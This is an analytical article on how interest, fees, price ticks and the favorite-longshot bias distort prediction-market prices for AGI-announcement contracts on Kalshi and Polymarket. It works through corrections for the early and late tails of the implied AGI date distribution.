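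*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006), a reply to Manski, argues that prices are usually close to the average belief under a broad class of models. The two sides disagree largely about how people decide how much to bet. If the same ten traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, the enthusiast spends only about $27, and the price is exactly 3.9 cents. If each trader wants just one contract, nine sellers compete for one buyer, and the price falls to 1 cent.

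Disagreement therefore explains overpriced longshots only if people bet roughly fixed sums. That is plausible on Kalshi, where the median trade in Bürgi and colleagues' data was $35. They think traders following the logarithmic rule would bet more.

However, Moskowitz and Vasudevan found that people placed a much larger share of bets on extreme underdogs than on moderate ones. If disagreement were the only cause, extreme underdogs should attract only the few bettors with the most unusual opinions.

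### What if some traders know more than others?

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) show how private information can produce the bias at a racetrack. Suppose two horses look equally good, each bettor has a private tip that is right two times out of three, and everyone bets at the same moment. If one horse gets exactly one more bet than the other, the other tips cancel out, and the extra tip gives that horse a 2-in-3 chance, however many people bet. But the horse's share of the bets falls from two-thirds with three bettors to 50.5% with 101. As the number of informed bettors grows, the odds understate the favorite's chance by more. With few bettors or poor tips, the split of bets is mostly chance, and the bias reverses.

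On Polymarket, longshots lost the most in the markets with the most earlier trading, which fits this prediction. But the explanation only works if bettors can't react to the final odds. On an exchange they can see the price and keep trading, and in the model this would remove the bias.

Sellers may also raise prices to protect themselves against buyers with inside information. In the early 1990s Hyun Song Shin modeled a bookmaker who faces such buyers, and a maker on an exchange has the same problem. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and a fifth of the money ready to buy Yes belongs to insiders who will buy only if the event is going to happen. A seller who wants to break even must charge about 1.25 cents. If insiders hold half the money, the break-even price is about 2 cents. Competition among sellers keeps the markup this low, and a bookmaker with no rivals would charge much more.

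### A model of makers and takers

Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which traders disagree about probabilities and most of them share a mistake. Each trader acts on their own estimate in whichever way they expect to be most profitable. They can accept an existing offer as a "taker", which means paying a higher price plus a fee, or post their own offer as a "maker", which nobody may accept.

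Suppose takers can buy Yes at 6 cents, makers are bidding 4 cents, and a maker's offer has a 60% chance of being accepted. Kalshi's taker fee at 6 cents is about 0.4 cents. Someone who believes the probability is *b*, in cents, compares two expected profits:

taker: *b* − 6.4

maker: 0.6 × (*b* − 4)

Buying at once and posting a bid are equally good for someone who thinks the chance is about 10%. People who think it is higher buy at once (takers), while those who think it is between 4% and 10% post a bid and wait (makers). Takers therefore have more extreme opinions than makers and get worse prices, which explains why they lose more.

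Disagreement alone can't explain why makers also lose on cheap contracts. In a version of the model with accurate average beliefs, makers profit from the takers' extreme opinions, and they profit most on longshots, the reverse of what happened on Kalshi. The model fits only if the average belief leans toward 50%:

average belief = true probability + 0.09 × (50% − true probability)

Values between 0.06 and 0.12 also fit well, so fitting the data requires some bias of this kind. The spread of opinion is harder to estimate, because changing it has much the same effect as changing the chance of finding a partner.

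Bürgi and colleagues call the bias modest, but in their formula it is large for very unlikely events. When the true chance is 1%, the formula gives an average belief of 5.4%, compared with 1.6% from the racetrack formula. It gives 4.5% even for an impossible event. These estimates are hard to reconcile with their finding that contracts priced near 5 cents were overpriced by only one or two points. They fitted the model to percentage returns in ten broad price bands, so it is more useful as evidence that traders share a bias than as a guide to the right price for a 1% event.

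### Who loses money on longshots?

Experienced traders lose less on longshots than beginners do, but they still lose, which suggests that beginners are not the main source of the overpricing. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted Polymarket accounts into five groups by how long they had been active and how much they had traded. The two least experienced groups lost 38% and 44% of the money they put into longshots, and the other three lost between 22% and 24%.

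Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe see evidence against the idea that a distinct group of traders who like long odds sustains the bias. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. They lost 22.0%, and everyone else lost 20.3%.

The similar returns are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone who pays 2 cents for a contract worth 1 cent loses half the stake on average, so gamblers who drove up the price would lose no more per dollar than other people who paid it. The stronger evidence is that other accounts made nearly three-quarters of the purchases. A taste for long odds could still matter, but many people would have to share it.

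Impatience explains only part of the losses, since makers lost money as well as takers. Makers' losses don't seem to come from people selling to them just after bad news, before they can withdraw their offers, because prices didn't fall soon after makers bought. Among longshots that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could follow at every stage, later trades were about 5% above the maker's price after five minutes and 7% above it after a day. At payout, the same purchases had lost 36%. This pattern would suit buyers who hope to resell, as some buyers of the contract on Jesus's return may have, although the makers might not have been able to sell at those later prices.

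The bias can occur without fees. In markets with no reported fee, buyers of longshots lost 5.2% when each contract was counted equally and 20.8% when purchases were pooled, though the second figure could be due to chance. In markets with fees, buyers lost more on the first measure but gained on the second, so the comparison doesn't show whether fees increase the bias.

Losses on longshots were also no smaller in events with convertible No positions, where betting against several longshots takes less cash. With contracts counted equally, longshots lost 7.8% in these events and 5.9% elsewhere. This weakens the idea that a shortage of cash is the main cause, but percentage losses alone can't rule it out.

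When each contract counts equally, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, while below 10 cents the error never exceeded about half a point. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat this as evidence against misjudged probabilities as the cause, because misjudgment should matter most for very unlikely events. It should matter most there as a share of the price, but not in percentage points. The racetrack formula adds 0.6 points to a 1% chance and 1.4 points to a 10% chance. However, it adds almost nothing at 37%, so it can't explain the large error there. Disagreement might explain it, because it allows the largest gap between price and average belief at middling prices.

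These findings make it unlikely that inexperience, impatience or fees alone cause the overpricing. It could still come from a widespread tendency to give small chances too much weight, or from disagreement between traders with limited budgets. Sellers may also know more than buyers, but the Polymarket data don't show what anybody knew.

### Why sellers don't remove the error

A trader who sells Yes at 2 cents puts up 98 cents to gain 2. If the event has a 1% chance, the average profit is 1 cent, and a single loss wipes out the gains from 49 wins. The seller also has to estimate a very small probability accurately. At a true chance of 2% there is no profit, and at 3% the seller loses a cent on average. Someone who follows the logarithmic rule should put half their wealth into this bet if they are sure the chance is 1%, but only a quarter if they are sure it is 1.5%.

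If the trader has to wait three years, an average profit of about 1% is only about a third of a percent a year, which is less than the trader could earn on cash.

Yet the bias also appears in Kalshi contracts that close within days, so there must be other obstacles to correcting it. Bürgi and colleagues suggest three. First, the markets are small. In one market on the inflation rate, six days before the announcement, a buyer could get only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts at the best price. Second, the returns are risky. For makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more, the standard deviation of the return was 33%, many times their average gain. Third, traders may not have known about the bias. If so, it could shrink now that several studies have described it.

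Sellers' caution can make longshots overpriced even when buyers are right on average. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2024) models competing bookmakers who add a margin to cover their costs. The margin drives away more people who would back favorites than would back longshots. That leaves bookmakers more exposed to a longshot win, so if they dislike risk, they offer worse odds on longshots. Makers who sell many longshots on an exchange face a similar risk.

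The obstacle is even stronger at racetracks, because nobody there can bet against a longshot directly. Informed bettors can only back the other horses, and the track's cut makes them stop before the odds are accurate. In a two-horse race where the favorite has a 75% chance and the track keeps 20%, they stop once the favorite has 60% of the money, which leaves 40% on a horse with a 25% chance. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket can bet against a longshot directly and pay much lower fees, so errors this large should be rarer there.

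A seller can reduce the risk by betting against thousands of unrelated longshots. This doesn't work within an AGI ladder, where one early announcement would make every No contract with a later deadline lose at once.

### Who might overpay for an AGI contract?

None of these studies tested the explanations on AGI contracts, so applying them is a matter of inference.

Some buyers may be hedging. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 5% chance of an AGI announcement, which would halve their wealth. Under the logarithmic rule, a dollar would then be worth about twice as much to them, so they would pay up to 9.5 cents each for a small number of contracts. An investor with the same estimate whose wealth would double would pay only 2.6 cents. Hedging therefore raises the price only if the people who trade are mainly those who expect to lose from AGI. The small sums in these markets suggest that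 few people use them to insure against losing their careers, and a contract that pays out when AGI is announced is poor insurance against the effects of the technology itself.

Buyers with inside information differ from other buyers because a contract may be worth more to them than it costs. Yes would be underpriced until they had finished buying, although sellers who feared trading against them would ask for a higher price. Kalshi bans such trading, but a ban may not remove the fear. Inside information should matter most in the last months before a deadline, since even a company's own staff may know little when the deadline is still several years away.

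Enthusiasm seems the most likely reason for overpricing. People disagree widely about AGI dates, the markets are thin, and skeptics earn little by tying up money for years, so a few enthusiasts with fixed budgets could keep the price well above the average belief, as in the ten-trader example. The tendency to overweight small chances probably matters less for a contract like OpenAI's first rung, which cost 15 cents in April 2026. At that price, the racetrack formula implies an error of about 1.4 points, while in Manski's model the average belief could be anywhere from 2% to 28%.

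## How much do these effects add to very early AGI dates?

On April 21, 2026, traders on Kalshi were bidding 13 cents and asking 14 for a contract that pays if any company announces AGI before 2027. The midpoint implied a 13.5% chance, with 255 days left. Waiting costs and the usual overpayment for longshots probably added 1.5 to 2.5 points to that figure, which would put the real chance at 11% or 12%. The same effects cause more distortion in prices of a cent or two, in the price differences between neighboring deadlines, and in markets that sell each range of dates as a separate contract.

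### The contract on an announcement before 2027

If the price sits in the middle of the no-trade range, the midpoint formula can be turned around to give the probability:

*p* = 1/2 + (*c* − 1/2) / *D*

At 4% annual interest, a dollar paid in 255 days is worth 97.2 cents today, so a price of 13.5 cents implies a probability of 12.5%, and lock-up accounts for the other 1 percentage point. If positions earn 3.25% interest, waiting costs 0.75% a year, and lock-up accounts for 0.2 percentage points.

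Enthusiasts may have bid the price higher in the range, to the level at which skeptics are just willing to sell. In that case, locking up skeptics' money until the market resolves adds 2.5 points to the price if the money earns no interest, and 0.5 points if it does. If skeptics expect to earn 10% elsewhere, these figures rise to about 6 and 4 points.

The bid and ask were one cent apart, the smallest gap a one-cent tick allows, so rounding could make the midpoint half a point too high or too low. Kalshi's taker fee at this price is 0.8 cents per contract, which could deter traders from correcting an error of that size in either direction.

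At a price of 13.5 cents, the estimated error from the bias is 1.3 points, based on the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi prices. The estimate is 1.4 points using either their results for markets in which several outcomes can win, as in a ladder, or the racetrack formula.

| Effect on the 13.5-cent midpoint | Points added |
|---|---|
| Lock-up at 4%, no interest on positions | 1.0 |
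| Lock-up at 4%, positions earn 3.25% | 0.2 |
| One-cent tick | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Taker fee | −0.8 to +0.8 |
| Overpaying for longshots | 1.3 |

Adding lock-up and bias gives 1.5 points with interest and 2.3 without, for a probability of 12.0% or 11.2%.

The bias figure comes from the last ten days before contracts closed, and errors over longer periods tend to be larger. The Intrade markets that Page and Clemen studied lasted 205 days on average, which is closer to this case. In those markets, contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time. The same proportional correction to the log odds would turn a price of 13.5 cents into a probability of 9.2%, and the correction for political markets would turn it into about 6%. These figures already include the cost of waiting, so they replace both the lock-up and bias rows in the table.

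A probability as low as 5% or 6% seems doubtful, because skeptics could have earned a good return by buying No. Someone who put the chance at 5% could have bought No for 87 cents plus the fee and expected to get back 95 cents, a return of about 8% in 255 days. Someone who put it at 11% would have expected only 1.4%, or 2% a year, before any interest from Kalshi. So traders would have had good reason to correct an eight-point error but little reason to correct a two-point one. This isn't conclusive, since Polymarket traders passed up similar returns before the 2024 election.

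Another Kalshi contract, on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, allows a rough check. Solflare's April listing had it at 15%, a point or two higher than the contract on an announcement by any company. An OpenAI announcement would normally count for both, so the prices look inconsistent, although the quotes may be from different days and the any-company contract has stricter wording. Errors of a point or two on each contract could produce the gap.

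The largest uncertainty is how widely traders disagree. In Manski's model, where traders bet fixed budgets, a price of 13.5 cents is compatible with an average belief from 2% to 25%. Nobody has measured how far the prices of AGI contracts depart from traders' average belief, so we can't use this range to correct them.

### The last days before a deadline

Now suppose a week is left, no company has announced anything, and everyone puts the chance at 0.2%. Waiting a week for the payout costs less than a tenth of a cent. Including the fee on a large order, a trader would sell Yes for about 0.3 cents. If the exchange allows only whole cents, the lowest offer is 1 cent, so the whole-cent tick accounts for 0.7 cents of the price. In April, the tick could account for at most half a cent of the 13.5-cent price.

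A website's figure would be off by less than a percentage point whether it shows the midpoint or the last trade. That error matters only to someone trying to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.2% chance.

Prices of several cents shortly before a deadline need a different explanation. A plausible one in the autumn of 2026 was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested AGI was already here. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he called the release of the company's model GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era." Asked about AGI itself, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

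Brockman's wording reads more like a personal opinion than a company announcement. But he is one of the most senior people at OpenAI. A slightly more formal version of the same sentence might have been enough for the OpenAI contract to pay out, so paying 5 cents for it in September wasn't necessarily foolish.

The buyer also didn't need to believe that Astra was AGI. AGI Society points out that Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who made a similar claim, gave no definition or test. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well an AI agent copes with unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A company could cite the higher score to justify announcing AGI or the lower one to justify waiting.

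### Differences between rungs

Estimating the chance of an announcement in a particular quarter or year means subtracting one contract's price from another's, which combines the errors in both. In Kalshi's any-company ladder, the contract for before October 2027 had a bid of 38 cents and an ask of 46, and the one for before 2028 had a bid of 42 and an ask of 50. The midpoints are 42 and 46, so the last quarter of 2027 appears to have a 4% chance.

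A trader could bet on that quarter by buying Yes on the later deadline for 50 cents and No on the earlier one for 62. At least one of the two contracts is certain to pay a dollar, so the bet on the quarter costs 12 cents. A trader betting against the quarter would in effect sell Yes on the later deadline at 42 cents and buy Yes on the earlier one at 46, losing 4 cents from the start. The quotes are therefore consistent with any value from −4 to 12 cents for the quarter, which means any probability from 0% to 12%, since a probability can't be negative.

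Each rung's midpoint is 4 cents from its bid and its ask, about a tenth of a 42-cent price. The difference between two rungs' midpoints is 4 cents, but it could be off by 8 cents, twice the estimate, because the errors in the two prices can add up.

Estimates for longer intervals are more reliable because the difference between the prices grows while the bid-ask spreads stay about the same. The contract for before 2027 has a bid of 13 cents and an ask of 14. Combined with the 2028 quotes, these prices imply a 28% to 37% chance of an announcement during 2027, with a midpoint of 32.5%. This full-year estimate is useful even though the one for the last quarter of 2027 is close to worthless.

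Wide spreads could also explain why PredictMarketCap's March prices put the chance of an AGI announcement at 51% by April 2028 but only 48% by July 2028. If these prices were midpoints and each contract had an eight-cent spread, a trader trying to profit from the inconsistency would have had to buy July at 52 cents and sell April at 47. The trader would have lost 5 cents unless the announcement came between the two deadlines.

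The cost of waiting has little effect on the difference between these two rungs. With about a year and a half to go and interest at 4%, correcting both for lock-up changes the probability for the last quarter of 2027 from 4.0% to 4.2%. The cost matters more when the event is very unlikely. Suppose everybody agrees that an event is impossible, but some people buy Yes anyway at the lowest price sellers will accept. If positions earned no interest, contracts with one, two and three years left would cost 3.9, 7.7 and 11.3 cents. Subtracting them gives a chance of almost 4% in each year, which comes entirely from the interest rate but looks like a sensible forecast of a small, steady risk. If positions earned 3.5%, the same calculation would give half a percent a year.

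### Separate contracts for each range of dates

An exchange could also divide the calendar into ranges that don't overlap, such as the first and second halves of 2027, and sell one contract for each. Exactly one would pay a dollar. Polymarket uses this format for ranges of Anthropic's valuation. Small errors add up in this format because every unlikely range has its own price floor.

Suppose a market has ten date ranges, four of which have a true probability of 0.2% each. Those four should cost 0.8 cents in total, but with a one-cent tick they might each trade at 1 cent. If the other six are priced correctly, at 99.2 cents in total, all ten add up to $1.032. Forecasters usually deal with a total above a dollar by dividing every price by it. The four unlikely ranges then get 4/103.2, or 3.9%, instead of 0.8%. If they are the four earliest ranges, a reader would conclude that there is almost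 a 4% chance of AGI very soon.

Rescaling does so little because it lowers every price by the same percentage. The four cheap contracts contain all of the 3.2 cents of error, but they give up only 0.12 cents between them. The six contracts that were right give up the other 3.1 cents. In general, if *k* ranges trade at a floor of *f* and have a combined true probability of *q*, and the others are priced correctly, rescaling gives the *k* ranges a total of:

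*kf* / (1 + *kf* − *q*)

The result grows with the number of ranges. Splitting the same early years into eight ranges instead of four would raise it to 7.5%, even though their combined probability would still be 0.8%.

A ladder avoids this. With the same probabilities, the fourth rung would be worth 0.8 cents and might trade at 1 cent, so the total would be only 0.2 points too high.

Rescaling also distorts probabilities when bid-ask spreads are wide. In Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation, the asking prices for the seven valuation ranges added up to $1.115, mostly because a few ranges had wide spreads. Dividing by that total lowers every price by the same proportion. The favorite's 68.3 cents becomes 61%, below its bid-ask midpoint of 65.5%. The range from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion, whose ask of 11.1 cents was far above its bid, becomes 10%, still above its midpoint of about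 7%.

Having money locked up until a market pays out can add to the problem. Suppose the four early ranges are impossible, the market pays out in a year, positions earn no interest, and traders can earn 4% elsewhere. Each early range could trade at up to 3.9 cents, or 15.7 cents in all, which becomes 13.6% after rescaling. Betting against all ten ranges would cost $8.84 and pay $9 a year later, a return of only 1.8%, so traders would have no reason to correct the prices.

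Polymarket's convertible No positions would prevent much of this. A trader who bought No on all ten ranges could exchange them for $9 at once, so the bids for Yes can't add up to much more than a dollar. But a trader who bets against only the four impossible ranges gets three dollars back right away and has to wait for the fourth, so those ranges can still cost about 1 cent each. If the likely ranges were underpriced by the same total, all ten prices would add up to exactly a dollar and rescaling would change nothing. The early tail would still be 3.9% when it should be zero.

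### When is a few percent information?

What a price of 4 cents on the first rung implies about the event's probability depends mainly on how long the money is tied up and whether it earns interest. The middle column of the table shows how low the probability could be before someone who can earn 4% elsewhere would do better by betting against the event. The last column subtracts a further 1.6 points, the error that Bürgi and colleagues' line gives at 4 cents.

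| First rung at 4 cents | Lowest probability, allowing for lock-up | Also allowing for overpaying |
|---|---|---|
| One year left, no interest | 0.1% | about 0% |
| One year left, 3.5% interest | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| One month left, no interest | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| One month left, 3.5% interest | 4.0% | 2.4% |

In the first row, which would describe a new one-year AGI contract on Polymarket without holding rewards, the entire tail could be an artifact. In the other three rows, about half of the tail probably reflects a real chance. That estimate is an average over many contracts, and individual contracts can differ. For example, the contract on Jesus's return reportedly cost about 3 cents at the end of 2025, when neither waiting costs nor the tick could explain the price.

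Following the price over time helps separate the causes. A 4-cent price that came entirely from lock-up should fall to about 2 cents after six months and to 0.3 cents with one month left. If it stays at 4 cents, either traders see a real chance or some buyers are willing to overpay. A sudden change is more informative than the level, because interest rates and price steps rarely change overnight. If the midpoint went from 2 cents to 5 on the day of a statement like Brockman's, and more than a few dollars changed hands, traders had probably concluded that an announcement was more likely. Excited newcomers could cause the same jump, but it should then fade within days.

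If the contract with the earliest date trades well above 10 cents, its price is mostly informative, at least about whether AGI will be announced by then. The April price would stay above 10% after any of the corrections except the largest, which either use Intrade's prices or assume that skeptics demand a high return.

Whether investors expect AGI to transform the economy is a separate question, and bond markets can't reveal small differences in that expectation. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. By that rule, raising the chance of a ten-point jump in growth from 11% to 13% would add 0.2 points. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, so a 0.2-point difference would be too small to pick out.

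## How much do they add to very late AGI dates?

The late tail is one minus the price of the last rung, or roughly that rung's No price. Waiting costs pull prices toward 50 cents, so they make the late tail too large when the last rung costs more than 50 cents and too small when it costs less. For Kalshi's two AGI ladders, this error is probably three points or less in either direction. Assumptions about the years after the last deadline matter much more, because no contract covers those years.

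### The last rung of each ladder

In April 2026, the last rung of the any-company ladder, for an announcement before 2031, had a bid of 62 cents and an ask of 65. The midpoint of 63.5 cents leaves a late tail of 36.5%. With 4.7 years to go and interest at 4%, a dollar paid at the deadline was worth 82.9 cents. If the price sits in the middle of the no-trade range, the midpoint formula gives:

*p* = 0.5 + (0.635 − 0.5) / 0.829 = 0.663

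The late tail should then be 33.7%, so the price makes it about 3 points too high.

In June 2026, the last contract in the OpenAI ladder, for an announcement before 2030, cost 45 cents. That implies a late tail of 55%, the chance of no announcement before 2030. Because the price is below 50 cents, the correction raises the late tail instead of lowering it. The formula gives a 44.2% chance of an announcement and a late tail of 55.8%, so the quoted tail is 0.8 points too low.

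In general, the quoted late tail is too high by:

(*c* − 1/2) × (1/*D* − 1)

With 4.7 years left, the second factor is 0.21, so every ten cents of a contract's price above 50 cents adds about two percentage points to the implied chance of a late date. The error is largest when the event is certain to happen by the deadline. The contract would then cost 91.4 cents, and a reader would infer an 8.6% chance of a late date when the true chance is zero.

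Interest on positions removes most of this error. At the 3.25% rate that Kalshi paid in early 2026, the error shrinks to 0.5 points for the any-company ladder and 0.1 points for the OpenAI ladder.

### Yes can pay years before No

The formula assumes that both sides wait for the deadline, but on Kalshi the buyer of Yes often doesn't have to. According to Octagon AI's *Will a supervolcano erupt before 2050?* (2026), Kalshi's contract on that question will close early if a supervolcano erupts. Anyone betting against an eruption has to wait until the end of 2049.

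If the AGI contracts work the same way, waiting is more costly for people who bet on a late date. In April, prices on the any-company ladder implied a 13.5% chance of an announcement before 2027, 32.5% in 2027 and 17.5% from 2028 to 2030. If announcements were spread evenly within each period, a winning Yes contract on the last rung would pay out after an average of 1.6 years, while a winning No contract would pay out after 4.7 years.

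Let *D*ʏ be the value today of a dollar paid on the day of the announcement, averaged over the possible days before the deadline. The middle of the no-trade range is then:

[*pD*ʏ + 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*] / 2

With *D*ʏ at 0.939, a price of 63.5 cents implies a 62.2% chance of an announcement and a late tail of 37.8%. The quoted 36.5% is then about a point too low instead of three points too high. The price at which the error changes sign has moved from 50 cents to:

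(1 − *D*) / [(1 − *D*) + (1 − *D*ʏ)]

Here that is 74 cents. The 50-cent rule is exact only if Yes and No take equally long to pay out. Gebele and Matthes likewise base their discount on the time traders expect to wait for payout, which can be much shorter than the time to the deadline.

The table shows the probability of very late AGI dates after each correction. For the OpenAI ladder, the April prices suggest that a winning Yes contract takes about 1.4 years to pay out on average.

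| Late tail | Any company, 2031 or later | OpenAI, 2030 or later |
|---|---|---|
| As quoted | 36.5% | 55.0% |
| Both sides paid at the deadline, no interest | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Both sides paid at the deadline, 3.25% interest | 36.0% | 55.1% |
| Yes paid on announcement, no interest | 37.8% | 57.7% |
| Yes paid on announcement, 3.25% interest | 36.8% | 55.5% |

With interest, every corrected figure is within half a point of the quoted one, which is less than the any-company contract's own bid-ask spread.

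All of these figures assume that the price is in the middle of the no-trade range, which may be wrong. If Yes pays on announcement and positions earn no interest, nobody who puts the chance between 56% and 68% has a reason to trade at 63.5 cents. The late tail could then be anywhere from 32% to 44%. If positions earn 3.25% interest, the 56% to 68% range narrows to between 62% and 64%. This is a good reason to trust Kalshi's long contracts more than those on an exchange that pays no interest, at least if the people who set the price would otherwise hold something like Treasury bills.

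There is little direct evidence on whether interest works this well over several years. In February 2026, Maresca noted that no market longer than a year and a half had run from start to finish since Kalshi and Polymarket began paying interest. The older Intrade data can't answer the question either. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted model to a contract two years from payout, it gave implausibly large errors of more than 30 points for events with a true probability of 5% or 95%.

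### Other effects on the last rung

The favorite-longshot bias has little effect at these prices. Based on the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi prices, the probability of a very late AGI date is 0.4 percentage points too high in the market for any company and 0.2 points too low in the one for OpenAI.

A general preference for Yes could matter more. In Bartlett and O'Hara's single-company group, contracts priced in the forties were overpriced by 8.6 points. If OpenAI's last rung were overpriced by the same amount, the late tail would be about 64% instead of 55%. Few of those contracts resemble this one, so the figure is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

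Another effect would make the late tail too high. Some people expect money to be worth much less to them, or nothing at all, after AGI arrives. Someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2031 at 90%, but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterward, values a Yes contract at 45 cents and won't pay 63.5 cents for it. If many people who expect AGI soon think this way, they stay out of the market and the Yes price is too low. The effect is proportional to the probability, so it takes more cents off a likely rung than an unlikely one. Nobody seems to have measured it, but it is probably weak here because the contract pays after an announcement, when money may still be worth as much as before.

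### The median stays put and the mean moves

If Yes and No take equally long to pay, the midpoint formula never moves a price across 50 cents. So the date at which a ladder reaches 50% stays the same, while both tails grow. The table shows an invented ladder with interest at 4%.

| Deadline | True probability | Price, no interest | Price, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 3.9¢ | 2.2¢ |
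| 3 years | 20% | 23.4¢ | 20.4¢ |
| 5 years | 50% | 50.0¢ | 50.0¢ |
| 8 years | 75% | 68.2¢ | 74.0¢ |
| 12 years | 90% | 74.8¢ | 87.7¢ |
| Late tail | 10% | 25.2% | 12.3% |

Without interest, the early tail gains two percentage points and the late tail gains fifteen. The late tail gains more because its contract has twelve years to run instead of one.

The mean is sensitive to the late tail. If we place each interval's probability at its center and assume that anything after year 12 happens in year 20, the true mean is 6.7 years, but the prices without interest imply 8.4. A forecast that reports the mean of such a ladder is therefore about 1.7 years too late because of the interest rate. The median is five years in both cases.

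The correction leaves the median unchanged only if traders all discount at the same rate, every price is in the middle of its no-trade range, and Yes doesn't pay early. If Yes pays on the day of the event, a five-year contract at 50 cents means a true probability of about 48%, so the true median is slightly later than the prices imply. If eager buyers have pushed the price to the top of its range, the true probability is only 39%, and the median could be off by a year or more. A median that falls between two contract dates also shifts a little, because the correction differs from one contract to the next.

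The last rung of the OpenAI ladder cost 45 cents, so the prices show only that the median falls after 2029.

### When a later deadline costs less

A later rung can cost less than an earlier one even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening within five years, the chance within ten years is also 99%, and each contract pays only at its own deadline. At 4% interest, the midpoints are:

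five years: 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.819 = 90.1 cents

ten years: 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.670 = 82.8 cents

Subtracting one from the other would give the years in between a probability of minus seven percent. This matches Gebele and Matthes's prediction that when two near-certain contracts are equally sure to pay, the one that pays later costs less.

A trader could buy Yes on the later date for 82.8 cents and No on the earlier one for 9.9, a total of 92.7 cents. At least one of the two must pay a dollar, but it will almost certainly be the ten-year contract, so the 7.8% gain would take ten years, or about 0.75% a year. Anyone who can earn 4% elsewhere won't make the trade that would correct the prices. If positions earn 3.5%, the midpoints are 97.8 and 96.6 cents, which are still in the wrong order but differ by only about a cent.

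If both contracts pay as soon as the event happens, waiting costs no longer explain why the one with the later deadline would be priced lower. An event in year three would pay both in year three, and only the later contract can pay after the earlier deadline, so it is worth at least as much. Both ends of its no-trade range are also at least as high. It can still be quoted below the earlier contract, because each quote can fall anywhere in its own range.

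Waiting costs also can't explain why the April 2028 contract cost more than the July 2028 contract in PredictMarketCap's March prices. Both prices were so close to 50 cents that waiting costs would pull them toward 50 by at most a fifth of a cent.

### Contracts that run to 2045 and beyond

Kalshi's AGI ladders stop at 2030 and 2031, but it lists contracts on other subjects with deadlines as late as 2099. Those contracts show how unlikely outcomes trade when the wait is very long. The quotes below are for April 9, 2026, and come from *kalshi scraper*, a public dataset of the exchange's prices. The fourth column gives the yearly return, including 3.25% interest, to someone who sells Yes at the bid and turns out to be right. The last column gives the lowest probability at which a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere would have no reason to sell.

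| Contract | Bid | Ask | Return if it never happens | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zohran Mamdani becomes US president before 2045 | 7.3¢ | 10¢ | 3.7% | 0% |
| Nick Fuentes becomes US president before 2045 | 16¢ | 18¢ | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Humans colonize Mars before 2050 | 17.2¢ | 21.9¢ | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| A supervolcano erupts before 2050 | 20.1¢ | 24.3¢ | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Mamdani, the mayor of New York, was born in Uganda and can't become president unless the Constitution changes. Fuentes is a far-right internet broadcaster. The Mars contract requires a self-sufficient colony of at least ten people that lasts for a year. None of these events looks 10% or 20% likely, yet betting against one returns about as much as a safe bond, and the bettor loses the whole stake if it happens.

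The returns are close to 4%, as they would be if sellers stopped selling when a bet returned no more than a government bond. With only four contracts, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the lock-up explanation better than the idea that traders believe there is a one-in-five chance of a supervolcano eruption.

The supervolcano price has other problems. Octagon AI notes that an eruption of the largest class, with at least 1,000 cubic kilometers of magma, has not happened in recorded history. Even if one happened every 20,000 years, the chance of one by 2050 would be about 0.1%. But traders complained that the rules don't define a supervolcano, and a small eruption at Yellowstone might count, which would make Yes far more likely. The price also jumped by nine points on two days in March and April without news that Octagon AI could find. On April 4 the site gave the probability as 31.5%,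 which was both the last trade and the asking price. Octagon AI's own model gave the same figure, and the site found no evidence of mispricing. Five days later, the midpoint was 22 cents.

The Mars contract has been steadier. Octagon AI reports that it traded between 16 and 21 cents from its opening in June 2025 to the spring of 2026. That stability could reflect a settled consensus, but it could also mean that waiting costs are holding the price up, since those costs fall very slowly when there are 24 years to go.

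The simple midpoint formula can also fail for contracts this long. A Yes contract on global warming passing 2°C before 2050 had a midpoint of 78 cents. Without interest, and with payment only at the deadline, the formula gives an impossible probability of 122%. With 3.25% interest, it gives 83%. Without interest, the formula would also price an impossible event in 2050 at 31 cents, well above every contract in the table. Traders evidently expect interest, early payment, or a chance to sell before the deadline.

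Some contracts with distant deadlines can also settle much earlier. Kalshi's contracts on who will be the next pope run to 2070, but they should settle when the next pope is elected. Seven cardinals had bids between 2.2 and 4.2 cents, far below the prices in the table. The contract on Elon Musk visiting Mars has a 2099 deadline but also ends if he dies, so its price of 10 to 13 cents covers a much shorter period than the time left until 2099.

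### Beyond the last rung

The any-company ladder puts 36.5% on 2031 or later. Its contracts would have the same prices however that 36.5% was divided among 2035, 2060 and never, so anyone who quotes a mean date has to assume a division.

That choice affects the mean more than any correction above. In the April prices, announcements before 2031 come in late 2027 on average. If all the remaining probability falls in 2035, the overall mean is late 2030. If it falls in 2060, the mean is late 2039. Correcting the late tail by three percentage points changes the 2030 mean by about two months and the 2039 mean by less than a year. If there is even a 1% chance that no announcement ever happens, the overall mean is not finite, and an analyst can only give the mean for the cases in which an announcement happens.

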